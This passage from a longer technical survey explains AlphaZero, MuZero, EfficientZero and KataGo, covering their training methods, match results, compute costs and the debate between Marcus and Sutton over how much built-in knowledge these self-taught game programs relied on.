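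AlphaZero also does not use symmetry in any of its three games, even though it would have been valid in Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game, and AlphaGo Zero used this in two ways. It trained on all eight versions of every position, and during a search it gave the network a randomly chosen version, so that errors tied to one orientation tended to average out. This would not work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the left and right sides of the board.

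AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's replacement test. It keeps a single network, updates it continually, and always plays with the latest weights. A bad update could therefore spoil the games the network learns from next, but this doesn't seem to happen much. In the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, December 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that independent training runs all reached similar strength.

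Finally, DeepMind used the same network design and search settings for AlphaZero in all three games, whereas it had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search for Go with an automatic procedure. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. The one exception given in the preprint is the noise that encourages exploration. Its parameter was 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. A second exception, given in the *Science* paper, is the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps.

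AlphaZero is a single algorithm, but it produced three separate players. DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each game, and nothing that one network learned was available to the others. The networks could not even share inputs and outputs, because each game has its own pieces and moves:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input grids | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves in the policy output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
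| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

These figures come from the preprint. DeepMind achieved the four-hour time in chess, which newspapers emphasized, by using 5,000 TPUs to play the games while 64 newer ones trained the network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games played in those first four hours. The *Science* paper gives 16 training chips instead of 64, and 13 days for Go instead of 34 hours.

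### The first matches

AlphaZero's opponent in chess was Stockfish 8, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for computer programs. In shogi it was Elmo, the 2017 world computer champion, and in Go it was the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Each match had 100 games at one minute per move:

| Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses |
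|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days (Go) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero played white, which moves first, in 25 of its 28 chess wins. If a draw counts as half a win, it scored 64 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Its margin in shogi was much larger.

AlphaZero's 60–40 win over AlphaGo Zero at Go doesn't show that its algorithm was better. If the two programs were equally strong, a given side would still win by at least that margin about 3 per cent of the time. AlphaZero had also learned from more than four times as many games, and each of its training steps used twice as many positions. The match does show that, given enough computing, a program could do without symmetry and the replacement test and still play at least as well. In the *Science* paper's rematch, AlphaZero won 61 per cent of the games.

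The chess result surprised specialists because AlphaZero examined so few positions. For at least four decades the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search, a version of the minimax procedure from Samuel's checkers program that skips any branch that cannot affect the choice of move. Stockfish 8 scored positions with a weighted sum of hand-made features such as pawn structure and king safety, and used many chess-specific rules to decide which lines to search more deeply. It examined 70 million positions per second. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand, nearly 900 times fewer, but used its network to choose them more selectively.

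Silver and colleagues suggest why a neural network works better with MCTS than with alpha-beta. A network's estimates contain occasional large errors. Alpha-beta search picks the highest or lowest estimate at each level, so it tends to pick out the errors. MCTS averages many estimates, which lets errors cancel. Suppose ten moves are all worth exactly 0 and the network's errors are independent, with a typical size of 0.1. The average of the ten estimates will usually be within a few hundredths of 0, while the highest will be about 0.15 on average. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it by running AlphaZero's network inside an alpha-beta search.

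### Was the Stockfish match fair?

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the "rather strange choice of time controls and Stockfish parameter settings". Stockfish had only one gigabyte for its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already analysed. At 70 million positions per second, it examined over four billion positions per move, so the table had less than one byte for each. The version used was a year old and ran 64 parallel threads, far more than its developers had tested thoroughly. With a fixed minute per move, it also could not use its rules for saving time on easy moves and spending it on critical ones.

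The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, thought Stockfish would have done better with an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. Nakamura also compared the match to a contest between a supercomputer and a laptop. That comparison confuses training with play. AlphaZero needed thousands of chips to learn but played on one machine with four, though those four could still run neural networks far faster than Stockfish's processors could have.

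DeepMind answered most of the objections with a longer rematch. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC championship, with 32 gigabytes for its hash table and a database of solved endgames. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could spend more time on some moves than others. In *Science*, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of 57 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points, and luck isn't a plausible explanation for so many more wins than losses. The better conditions for Stockfish seem to have roughly halved AlphaZero's lead, but the effect of each change is unknown because so many were made at once.

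The main rematch still used the 2016 champion. AlphaZero also played the development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, a variant with a strong opening book, and games that began from the opening positions of the 2016 championship. It won all of these matches, by a large margin according to the paper. It also beat Stockfish using a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, and won 46 per cent of its games against Elmo using a hundredth.

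There is no obviously fair way to compare AlphaZero's four TPUs with Stockfish's 44 processor cores. Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero would be very slow without them or something similar. DeepMind gave each program the kind of machine it was designed for, and estimated that one TPU ran neural networks about as fast as a Titan V graphics card. DeepMind also organised every match itself and never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could repeat the matches. By the time the *Science* paper appeared, Stockfish 10 had come out, and Kaufman thought it would probably beat AlphaZero under championship conditions.

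### What the strongest chess engines use today

Leela Chess Zero provided an independent test of the method. Gary Linscott, another Stockfish developer, announced the open-source program in January 2018. It follows AlphaZero's design, and volunteers generate the self-play games on their own computers. Early versions started with only the rules. In its first TCEC season, that April, Leela won one game out of 28, and only because its opponent crashed. In December it reached the final and lost to Stockfish by 49.5 to 50.5. It won the next final, in May 2019, by 53.5 to 46.5, and won another in 2020.

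These results are better evidence than DeepMind's own matches because they came from public tournaments against up-to-date versions of Stockfish. They suggest that AlphaZero's method could match the best conventional program, but that the conventional program was not far behind and could still improve.

Stockfish improved in 2020 by borrowing from its rival, adding a small neural network called NNUE to evaluate the positions at the ends of its search. The preprint had noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with faster hand-made scoring. NNUE overcame this because it is shallow enough to run very quickly. The new Stockfish beat Leela by 54.5 to 45.5 in that year's TCEC final and won every later final between the two up to season 27 in 2025. Leela came second again in season 28 and third in season 29, in 2026.

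Leela is a direct descendant of AlphaZero. Its network still supplies a policy and a value to a tree search, but since 2022 it has been a transformer, the type of network used in language models, instead of a stack of convolutional layers. By late 2024 most of its networks were also trained differently from AlphaZero's, by supervised learning on games from earlier self-play runs. A new network trained this way skips the stage of random play, although its data still come from programs that started there.

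Stockfish is less clearly a descendant of AlphaZero. It keeps alpha-beta search but now evaluates positions with a neural network, as AlphaZero does. Silver and colleagues wrote in *Science* that AlphaZero called into question the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently superior in chess. The belief was wrong as a claim about all programs, since Leela won two championships without alpha-beta. But Stockfish, the dominant program since 2020, combines alpha-beta with a learned evaluation, a hybrid that Kaufman had predicted in 2018.

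### How MuZero plans without a simulator

When AlphaZero looked ahead, it relied on the rules of the game to determine what the board would look like after each move, which moves would then be legal, and whether the game had ended. Many practical problems have no such rules. A robot pushing a cup, for instance, has no exact formula for where the cup will go. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns its own substitute for the rules and uses it to look ahead.

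MuZero has three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function *h* turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a set of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The prediction function *f* turns a hidden state into a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does with a board: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

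To consider a move in Go, AlphaZero places a stone on a simulated board, removes any captured stones, and passes the new position to its network. MuZero applies *h* once, to the real board, and then searches without simulating any boards. To consider a move, it feeds the hidden state and the move into *g*. It then applies *f* to the result, which gives it probabilities for the opponent's replies and a value for the position. To consider a reply, it applies *g* again. The tree search otherwise works much as before, with small changes for games that award points along the way.

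The hidden state only has to lead to correct predictions of the policy, the value and the reward. Training doesn't require it to resemble a board or to contain enough information to redraw the position. Earlier programs that learned a model of their surroundings often tried to predict the whole next image. This takes a lot of computation, and much of the image, such as the exact colour of the sky in a video game, may be irrelevant to choosing an action.

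All three functions learn together from stored games. The training program picks a position, applies *h*, and then applies *g* five times with the five moves that the players actually made. At each step it compares the predictions with what happened in the game, and adds up the errors:

l = Σ_(k=0..5) [l_r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l_v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l_p(π_(t+k), p^k)] + c‖θ‖².

The terms in the bracket measure how far the predicted reward is from the reward *u* that the game gave, the predicted value from the result *z*, and the predicted policy from the move probabilities π that the search produced at that later position. If a move captures five stones and *g* ignores the capture, the value and policy predictions after that move will probably be wrong. Training then corrects *g* as well as *f*, so the network learns the effects of the rules without being told them.

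In video games an episode can last half an hour, so waiting for the final result would make learning slow. MuZero instead adds up the real rewards for the next ten steps and uses the search's estimate for everything after that. It also discounts later rewards by 0.3 per cent per step, which gives that estimate a weight of about 97 per cent.

### What MuZero was still told

The paper's abstract states that MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". This is true of the search, with one exception, but the program as a whole still depended on the rules in several ways.

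The exception is the list of legal moves in the current position, which the program gets from the real game and uses to exclude illegal moves at the root of the search. Further down the tree there is no such check, so the search could in principle follow an illegal move. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this causes little trouble, because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same result after a final position.

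MuZero also needed ordinary implementations of Go, chess and shogi to train in, which updated the board, ended the game and reported the winner. Without the reported results, it would have had no reward to learn from. Its designers also specified how to represent positions and moves for the network. In chess, for example, they supplied the last 100 positions so that it could predict certain draws. MuZero resembles someone who is never taught the rules of chess but learns by playing thousands of games on a website programmed with them, which rejects illegal moves and displays the result.

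### MuZero's results

For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the network. After a million training steps, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though it used a smaller network for each evaluation, with 16 residual blocks instead of 20. These ratings come from games played at about a tenth of a second per move, so they are a weaker test than the long Stockfish rematch.

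A separate experiment in Go addressed the main worry about learned models, that small errors accumulate as the search looks further ahead. MuZero trained on sequences of only five moves, with searches of about a tenth of a second. When the researchers gave it up to ten seconds per move, it improved as much as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. At least in Go, the learned model was accurate enough for searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

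The researchers also tested MuZero on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program saw the last 32 frames of the screen together with the last 32 actions. Atari has no second player to copy, so this part of the work involves reinforcement learning and search but no self-play. To compare scores across games, researchers convert them into a percentage:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random).

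The percentages are scaled so that random play scores 0 and the human testers score 100. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.72, the human testers 30.47 and MuZero 864, or 2,999 per cent. In Pong, MuZero scored the maximum of 21, but this was only 118 per cent because the human testers were close to the limit. The percentages therefore depend on each game's scoring system as well as the program's skill.

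MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, compared with 1,921 per cent for the previous best program, R2D2, which did not plan ahead. MuZero did better in 42 of the games. It used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second, while R2D2 used 37.5 billion.

It scored below the human testers in six games, which a high median score doesn't show. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores an underground maze, it scored zero. Random play also scores zero there, so a program that starts from random behaviour may never receive a reward, and a model trained to predict rewards then has almost nothing to learn. In Venture it scored 0.4 points, while the human testers scored over a thousand. In Skiing and Solaris it did worse than random play.

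Looking ahead also mattered less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly with longer searches and levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the trained program played well even when it used only its policy. The researchers suggest that search helped less because the program's model of Atari was less accurate. Search was still useful during training. When they replaced MuZero's training target in Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without search, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

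MuZero's original dynamics function predicts only one next state, so it can't represent a roll of the dice. Stochastic MuZero, a version from 2022, added chance events and played backgammon. In the same year DeepMind announced the first practical use of MuZero, in video compression for YouTube. A variant of MuZero chose how strongly to compress each frame and reduced the data needed by an average of 4 per cent at the same quality.

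### EfficientZero and learning from two hours of play

A program can gain more experience of a board game by using more computing time, but a robot or a medical trial can't produce twenty million attempts. Ye, Liu and colleagues calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) that a professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to play the 21 million games of Go that AlphaZero played.

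MuZero's designers had already made a version, MuZero Reanalyze, that used data more efficiently. It repeats the search on old games with the latest network, which gives better training targets without any new play. With 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, it reached a median of 731 per cent, compared with 431 for the best earlier method at that scale. Ye and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Berkeley built EfficientZero on this version, but trained it with only about 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play. MuZero performed poorly with so little data, which they traced to three problems.

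One problem was that the model had too little information to learn from. A reward is a single number and is often zero. EfficientZero therefore adds another training target. After an action, the dynamics function predicts the next hidden state, and the representation function computes a hidden state from the actual next image. Training pulls the prediction towards the computed state. Each step now supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from, even if the player scores nothing. This partly reverses MuZero's principle that the hidden state need only predict rewards, values and policies, although EfficientZero still doesn't have to reconstruct the screen image.

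Another problem was timing. In Pong, if the player's bat stays still while the ball approaches, it is easy to see that the player will lose a point but hard to name the exact frame. MuZero predicts each reward separately and then adds them up, so uncertainty about the frame turns into errors that accumulate. The search only needs the total:

Q = (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1)) + γ^k v_k.

Here γ is the discount per step. EfficientZero uses a network to predict the whole sum in brackets, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix, from the sequence of hidden states. So it doesn't have to predict exactly when the point is lost.

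A program with only two hours of experience must reuse it many times. The remaining problem was that the stored rewards came from actions chosen by an earlier, weaker policy, so they can make a good position look worse than it is. EfficientZero starts from the real rewards and uses its current model to estimate the value of what follows.

With these changes EfficientZero reached a mean of 194 per cent of the human score and a median of 109 per cent. The previous best figures were about 70 and 41 per cent, judging by the improvements Ye and colleagues report. They describe EfficientZero as the first program to exceed human performance on Atari with so little data. Its scores were close to those of DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which reached a mean of 220 per cent and a median of 96 per cent with 500 times as much play.

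The two hours cover only time in the game, and the program then trains on that experience repeatedly. Its scores also varied widely between games, as MuZero's did. With a median of 109 per cent, it could have scored below the human level in nearly half of them. Ye and colleagues also tested EfficientZero on simulated robot-control tasks, where it had to learn from images. On some of these tasks it beat a standard method that received the exact state of the simulated robot.

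## How blank was the slate?

MuZero searched without a simulator, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero relied on one, and their designers supplied other things too. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both claim to use no human knowledge beyond the rules, so each lists the knowledge of the games its program was given. Most of the argument over whether these programs were blank slates is about things missing from those lists.

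### The papers' own lists

Silver and colleagues name four kinds of knowledge in AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a method of scoring, the grid shape of the board, and its symmetries. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues drop the rotations and reflections but add some settings that depend on the game:

| Knowledge | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring | Tromp-Taylor rules | Tromp-Taylor rules in Go; win, draw or loss in chess and shogi |
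| Inputs shaped like the board | 19 × 19 grids | Grids for each game, with extra ones for rules such as castling |
| Symmetry | Rotation, reflection, swapping colours | Board shown from the current player's side |
| Exploration noise | One setting, for Go | Scaled to the typical number of legal moves |
| Limit on game length | 722 moves, then scored | Similar in Go; a draw in chess and shogi |

The simulator does the most work, since every step of a search depends on it.

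DeepMind scored AlphaGo Zero's training games by Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of the rules of Go that gives a result for any position. People usually stop a game when the borders between territories are settled, and the scoring rules they use may give no clear answer before then. A program that starts with random moves can stop anywhere, so it needs rules that can score unsettled positions. For AlphaGo Zero's matches, DeepMind used ordinary Chinese rules.

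The limit on game length also matters mainly at the start of training, when a chess game between two random players might otherwise go on for a very long time. DeepMind based the limits for chess and shogi on how long games typically last, which is a small piece of knowledge about the games rather than part of their rules.

The format of the moves seems to matter little. When DeepMind replaced AlphaZero's board-shaped output in chess and shogi with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but ended with almost the same result. Neither list of built-in knowledge includes a rule for judging which unfinished positions are better, and AlphaGo Zero was even allowed to fill in its own eyes.

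### What the lists leave out

Silver and colleagues counted as knowledge whatever someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn another turn-based game. By that criterion, anything that would also work in the new game does not count, however much thought went into it. The lists therefore omit the tree search and the convolutional network, which DeepMind took from image recognition.

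They also omit the search settings, which DeepMind tuned automatically using a network from a preliminary training run. The tuning procedure tries some settings, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses the model to choose which settings to try next. For the 40-day run, DeepMind retuned them using the network from the three-day run. So although both networks started with random weights, they learned using search settings tuned with networks that had already trained on Go.

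The tuning probably passed on little knowledge of Go. It supplied a few numbers, not moves or positions. AlphaZero reused most of those numbers in chess and shogi and became superhuman at shogi, so they can't contain much that is specific to Go.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought that the omitted parts were the important ones. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes what any agent can do as a function of four things:

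cognition = f(a, r, k, e).

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing the world, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. For a program, "innate" means built in by the designers. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be minimal, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero meets none of these conditions. Its programmers wrote its tree search instead of having it learn to search. Its convolutional layers build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears on the board. The programmers also gave it the rules of Go and the layout of the board in advance.

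Marcus adds that the designers used their judgement to choose which assumptions to include, such as rotations and reflections for Go but not for chess. The designers also knew Go well. One of the paper's 17 authors was Fan Hui, the European champion, and ten had worked on the first AlphaGo.

Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. DQN had no rules, no game-specific symmetries and no tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried DQN on Go and that nobody reported its failure. He has no evidence for this, but he is probably right that DQN could not have played Go at AlphaGo Zero's level. He concludes that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to the structure that DQN lacked, and that it illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

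This is largely correct as a criticism of the phrase *tabula rasa*. But no program could meet Marcus's standard for a blank slate, as he more or less acknowledges. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for all problems. Any method has to favour some ways of generalising over others, so *a* can never be zero. It is more useful to ask how specific the built-in structure is to the particular game.

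### Is the structure specific to Go?

The natural reply to Marcus is that tree search and convolution are generic. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's search "general-purpose", and nobody could work out from its code that eyes keep a group of stones alive or that corners are easier to surround than the centre. The same methods have worked for many other games. Plaat describes Polygames, a software package inspired by AlphaGo Zero that has produced players for Hex, Othello and Havannah. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) mentions Galvanise Zero, an open-source program linked to General Game Playing, a field in which programs must play games their designers did not choose.

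However, the structure is generic only within one class of games. AlphaGo Zero's search flips the sign of the value at every level of the tree, which is correct only when the players alternate and one player's gain is the other's loss. It also assumes that each move has a single known result. Marcus concedes that the machinery may well be enough for superhuman play in two-player zero-sum games with perfect information and no chance, and says it may not be enough even for some other games. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether to call such structure "knowledge" and how much more structure other tasks would need.

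Marcus also notes that a person who knows Go can play on a larger or smaller board straight away, whereas AlphaZero might have to start from scratch. That limitation came from DeepMind's design, not from self-play. Wu later trained a single network, KataGo, to play on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 and under varying rules. But KataGo learned by practising on those boards, whereas a person can adapt to a new size without practice.

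Marcus also expected that a program that could play both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's specialised systems. MuZero played both less than two years later. It kept the tree search but replaced the supplied simulator with a learned one, so whether it has more built-in machinery than AlphaZero depends on what one counts. Like AlphaZero, it learned each game separately, so his complaint that these programs can't transfer what they learn between games still applies.

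Convolution may be less important than Marcus thought. He said he would be "astonished" if AlphaGo Zero worked as well after similar training without convolution or something that did the same job. Leela Chess Zero has used a transformer instead since 2022. But this is only a partial test of his view, because chess suits convolution less well than Go does, and by then the project had years of self-play games to learn from.

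### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same programs. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to make progress. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the methods that can use it outperform the others.

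Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he says, researchers built in what they knew, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from larger-scale search and learning. He calls the lesson "bitter" because researchers had wanted a different approach to succeed.

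Marcus counts tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counts search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computation. Sutton includes search among the "meta-methods" that designers should build in, because it helps a program discover things and does not contain what people have already discovered.

Convolution fits Sutton's scheme less easily. He says designers should not build in symmetries, because the world is too complex for our simple ideas about it. Yet he praises modern vision networks for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is itself a built-in symmetry. AlphaZero is just as mixed, since it ignored the rotational and reflection symmetries of Go, as Sutton would recommend, but kept convolution, as Marcus would.

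His essay also makes a more testable claim, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but eventually plateaus "and even inhibits further progress". Programs that copied AlphaGo Zero provide some evidence on this, because their designers disclosed much more than DeepMind did.

### What the replications added

One worry about AlphaGo Zero is that DeepMind might have used Go knowledge that its paper did not mention. The most careful check is Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which identifies several settings that DeepMind had not specified. For example, the Facebook team had to choose its own exploration constant for the search, and it decided to train the policy on the full distribution of visits throughout the game.

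They also found that, early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became too similar. The system corrected this by sampling equal numbers of White and Black wins. These are all engineering details that contain no Go strategy. With them in place, the program became superhuman after nine days on 2,000 graphics processors.

The evidence for "superhuman" play is the 20–0 record against professionals. Four players from the world's top 30 each played five games with no time limit, while the program had 50 seconds per move on a single graphics processor. If the games were independent, a 20–0 score implies a winning rate of at least 86 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The program that played them was a prototype whose training nobody could repeat, because Facebook had changed the code during it. Tian and colleagues rate the final,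 reproducible version about 150 Elo points higher.

Leela Zero, the volunteer project, is a less clean experiment, but it shows how robust the method is. Wu reports that bugs slowed its learning during the first 10 to 15 per cent of its run. In 2018, ELF's prototype beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18, but Leela Zero's later networks became considerably stronger than ELF. Those networks had twice as many layers, though, and learned partly from games played by ELF's networks, so Leela Zero's final strength didn't come entirely from its own games.

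### How much is Go knowledge worth?

The copies worked without Go strategy, but they don't show how much time such knowledge would have saved. KataGo is the best evidence on that, because Wu added back some knowledge of Go while still starting it from random play.

KataGo learns partly from hand-made features. Its network's inputs mark groups of stones with few liberties, the adjacent empty points that a group needs to avoid capture. They also mark areas that are provably safe and stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder, a forced chase that may run across the board. Two small rules also shorten the end of the game. Strictly speaking, then, KataGo's learning is not tabula rasa.

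Wu also gave the network more to predict. AlphaGo Zero's value learns only from who won. If a player loses because of a misjudgement in one corner, the training signal does not reveal which corner. KataGo also predicts the final score and the eventual owner of every point, so an error about that corner produces a correction there. The ownership part of its loss is

−w Σ_l Σ_p o(l, p) log ô(l, p), where w = 1.5/b².

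For each point *l* and player *p*, the target *o* is 1 if that player ends up owning the point, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. The network's prediction is *ô*, and *b* is the width of the board. Dividing by b² averages the sum over the board, and this average has a weight of 1.5. The loss for predicting the winner has the same weight, so in this sense predicting who will own each point counts about as much as predicting who will win.

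To measure the value of each addition, Wu removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days. The table shows how much more training the reduced program needed to reach the same strength:

| Removed from KataGo | Specific to Go? | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Go features and end-of-game rules | Yes | 1.55 times |
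| Mixing long and short searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration with corrected targets | No | 1.25 times |

If the effects multiply, the Go-specific additions together improve training efficiency by a factor of about 2.6 and the general ones by a factor of 3.6. The combined factor is about 9, compared with KataGo's overall advantage of about 50 over ELF. Wu suspects that the short runs underestimate the gains and that differences in software and infrastructure explain some of the remaining gap.

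The classification is also somewhat arbitrary. Wu counts the layers that summarise the board as general, but they help in Go partly because of ko, the rule against immediate repetition, which can make a move in one corner depend on threats in another. The ownership target is specific to Go, but it illustrates the general principle of predicting the parts of a result as well as the whole.

These numbers support a moderate version of each position. Marcus is right that knowledge still helps, and Wu writes that AlphaZero is "far from obsoleting" game-specific features. But a factor of 2.6 is small by Sutton's standards. If the price of computation halved every two years, a designer who left out all the Go knowledge could catch up in less than three years. The general improvements saved more computation, and they came from better methods rather than cheaper hardware, since KataGo and ELF trained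 on the same type of graphics processor. Sutton's essay has less about such methods than about raw computation.

Two-day runs can't show whether built-in knowledge eventually holds a program back. KataGo's later history suggests it doesn't have to. By 2022, when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* described it as the strongest publicly available Go program, KataGo had received nearly 30 times as much training as in its original run and still used its hand-made features. A version without them might have become even stronger, but nobody has run that comparison at the same scale. Wu's experiments also don't test the larger parts of Marcus's case, because every version of KataGo kept both tree search and convolution.

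### The price in experience

Whatever these programs lacked in knowledge they made up for in practice. A professional who played 10 games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three-day run, about 27 times as many:

| Training run in Go | Self-play games | Professional careers | Reported computing | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 27 | Incomplete | 3 × 10²² |
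| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 159 | Incomplete | 3 × 10²³ |
| AlphaZero | 21 million | 115 | 5,000 TPUs for 34 hours | 6 × 10²² |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million | 110 | 74 GPU-years | 1 × 10²³ |
| KataGo, 19 days | 4.2 million | 23 | 1.4 GPU-years | 2 × 10²¹ |

Nobody plays 10 serious games a day for 50 years, so the real ratios are higher. The number of games also doesn't include the positions evaluated during each search. With 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the three-day run involved evaluating up to 1.6 trillion positions.

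On the other hand, a professional learns from teachers and books what earlier players worked out. Silver and colleagues describe human Go knowledge as the product of millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games are a lot compared with one player's career, but not compared with that whole tradition, which it had to do without. People also come to the game with a general understanding of space, planning and opponents, which a count of games leaves out.

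The operation counts in the last column are rough estimates. A 20-block network has about 40 convolutional layers, each with some 590,000 weights applied at 361 points. Each application takes one multiplication and one addition, so evaluating a position once takes about 17 billion operations. Each estimate is this number, doubled for the 40-block network, multiplied by the number of games, moves per game and simulations per move. The estimates are probably somewhat high, because programs can reuse some evaluations. KataGo's figure is a fiftieth of ELF's, based on Wu's comparison.

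The result for the longer AlphaGo Zero run agrees with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times more than any earlier model. Both figures are estimates because DeepMind did not fully describe the hardware.

Published figures for AlphaZero's training compute disagree widely. Epoch AI gives only 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations in a table of training hardware. Training the network on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions would take roughly that many by itself, so the figure probably leaves out self-play, which is most of the computation. Estimates of chip time range from 19 to 178 TPU-years. The lower figure comes from running 5,000 TPUs for the 34 hours given in the preprint, and the higher from running them for the 13 days given in *Science*. Wu gives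 41 TPU-years.

ELF and KataGo are easier to compare because both groups reported their hardware. KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF's computing but played about a fifth as many games, some of them on smaller boards. Most of the reduction came from using less computing per game, with small networks at first and short searches on most moves. Wu's improvements reduced the number of games much less, and KataGo still needed 23 professional careers' worth of games to surpass ELF.

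## What did self-taught players find, and what did they miss?

In its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero worked out much of what Go players had taken centuries to learn. Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of the run. After three hours, the program captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can stay alive. After 70 hours, it played a game that involved several battles and was decided by half a point.

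AlphaGo Zero also found joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use. After ten hours of training, it most often played a weak corner move. By 47 hours, its most common corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner on the point three lines from both edges. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later played a new variation of it more often.

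AlphaGo Zero learned some things in a different order from people. Ladders, or forced chases, are among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. A likely reason is that whether a ladder works can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves ahead, while the network builds its evaluation from small local patterns.

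### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

Games show what a program does, but not whether its network contains anything like human ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this for chess. Each of the network's 20 blocks outputs a long list of numbers, z_d for block *d*. The researchers checked whether a simple formula, called a linear probe, could recover a human concept from them:

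g(z_d) = w·z_d + b.

The concepts included parts of Stockfish 8's scoring function, such as king safety, and simpler facts, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, the researchers fitted *w* and *b* on up to 100,000 positions from human games, leaving AlphaZero's weights unchanged, then tested the probe on new positions. They repeated this for every block and many stages of training.

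Many concepts were hard to recover from the raw board or from an untrained network, so the probes' accuracy on the trained network depended on what it had learned. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off.

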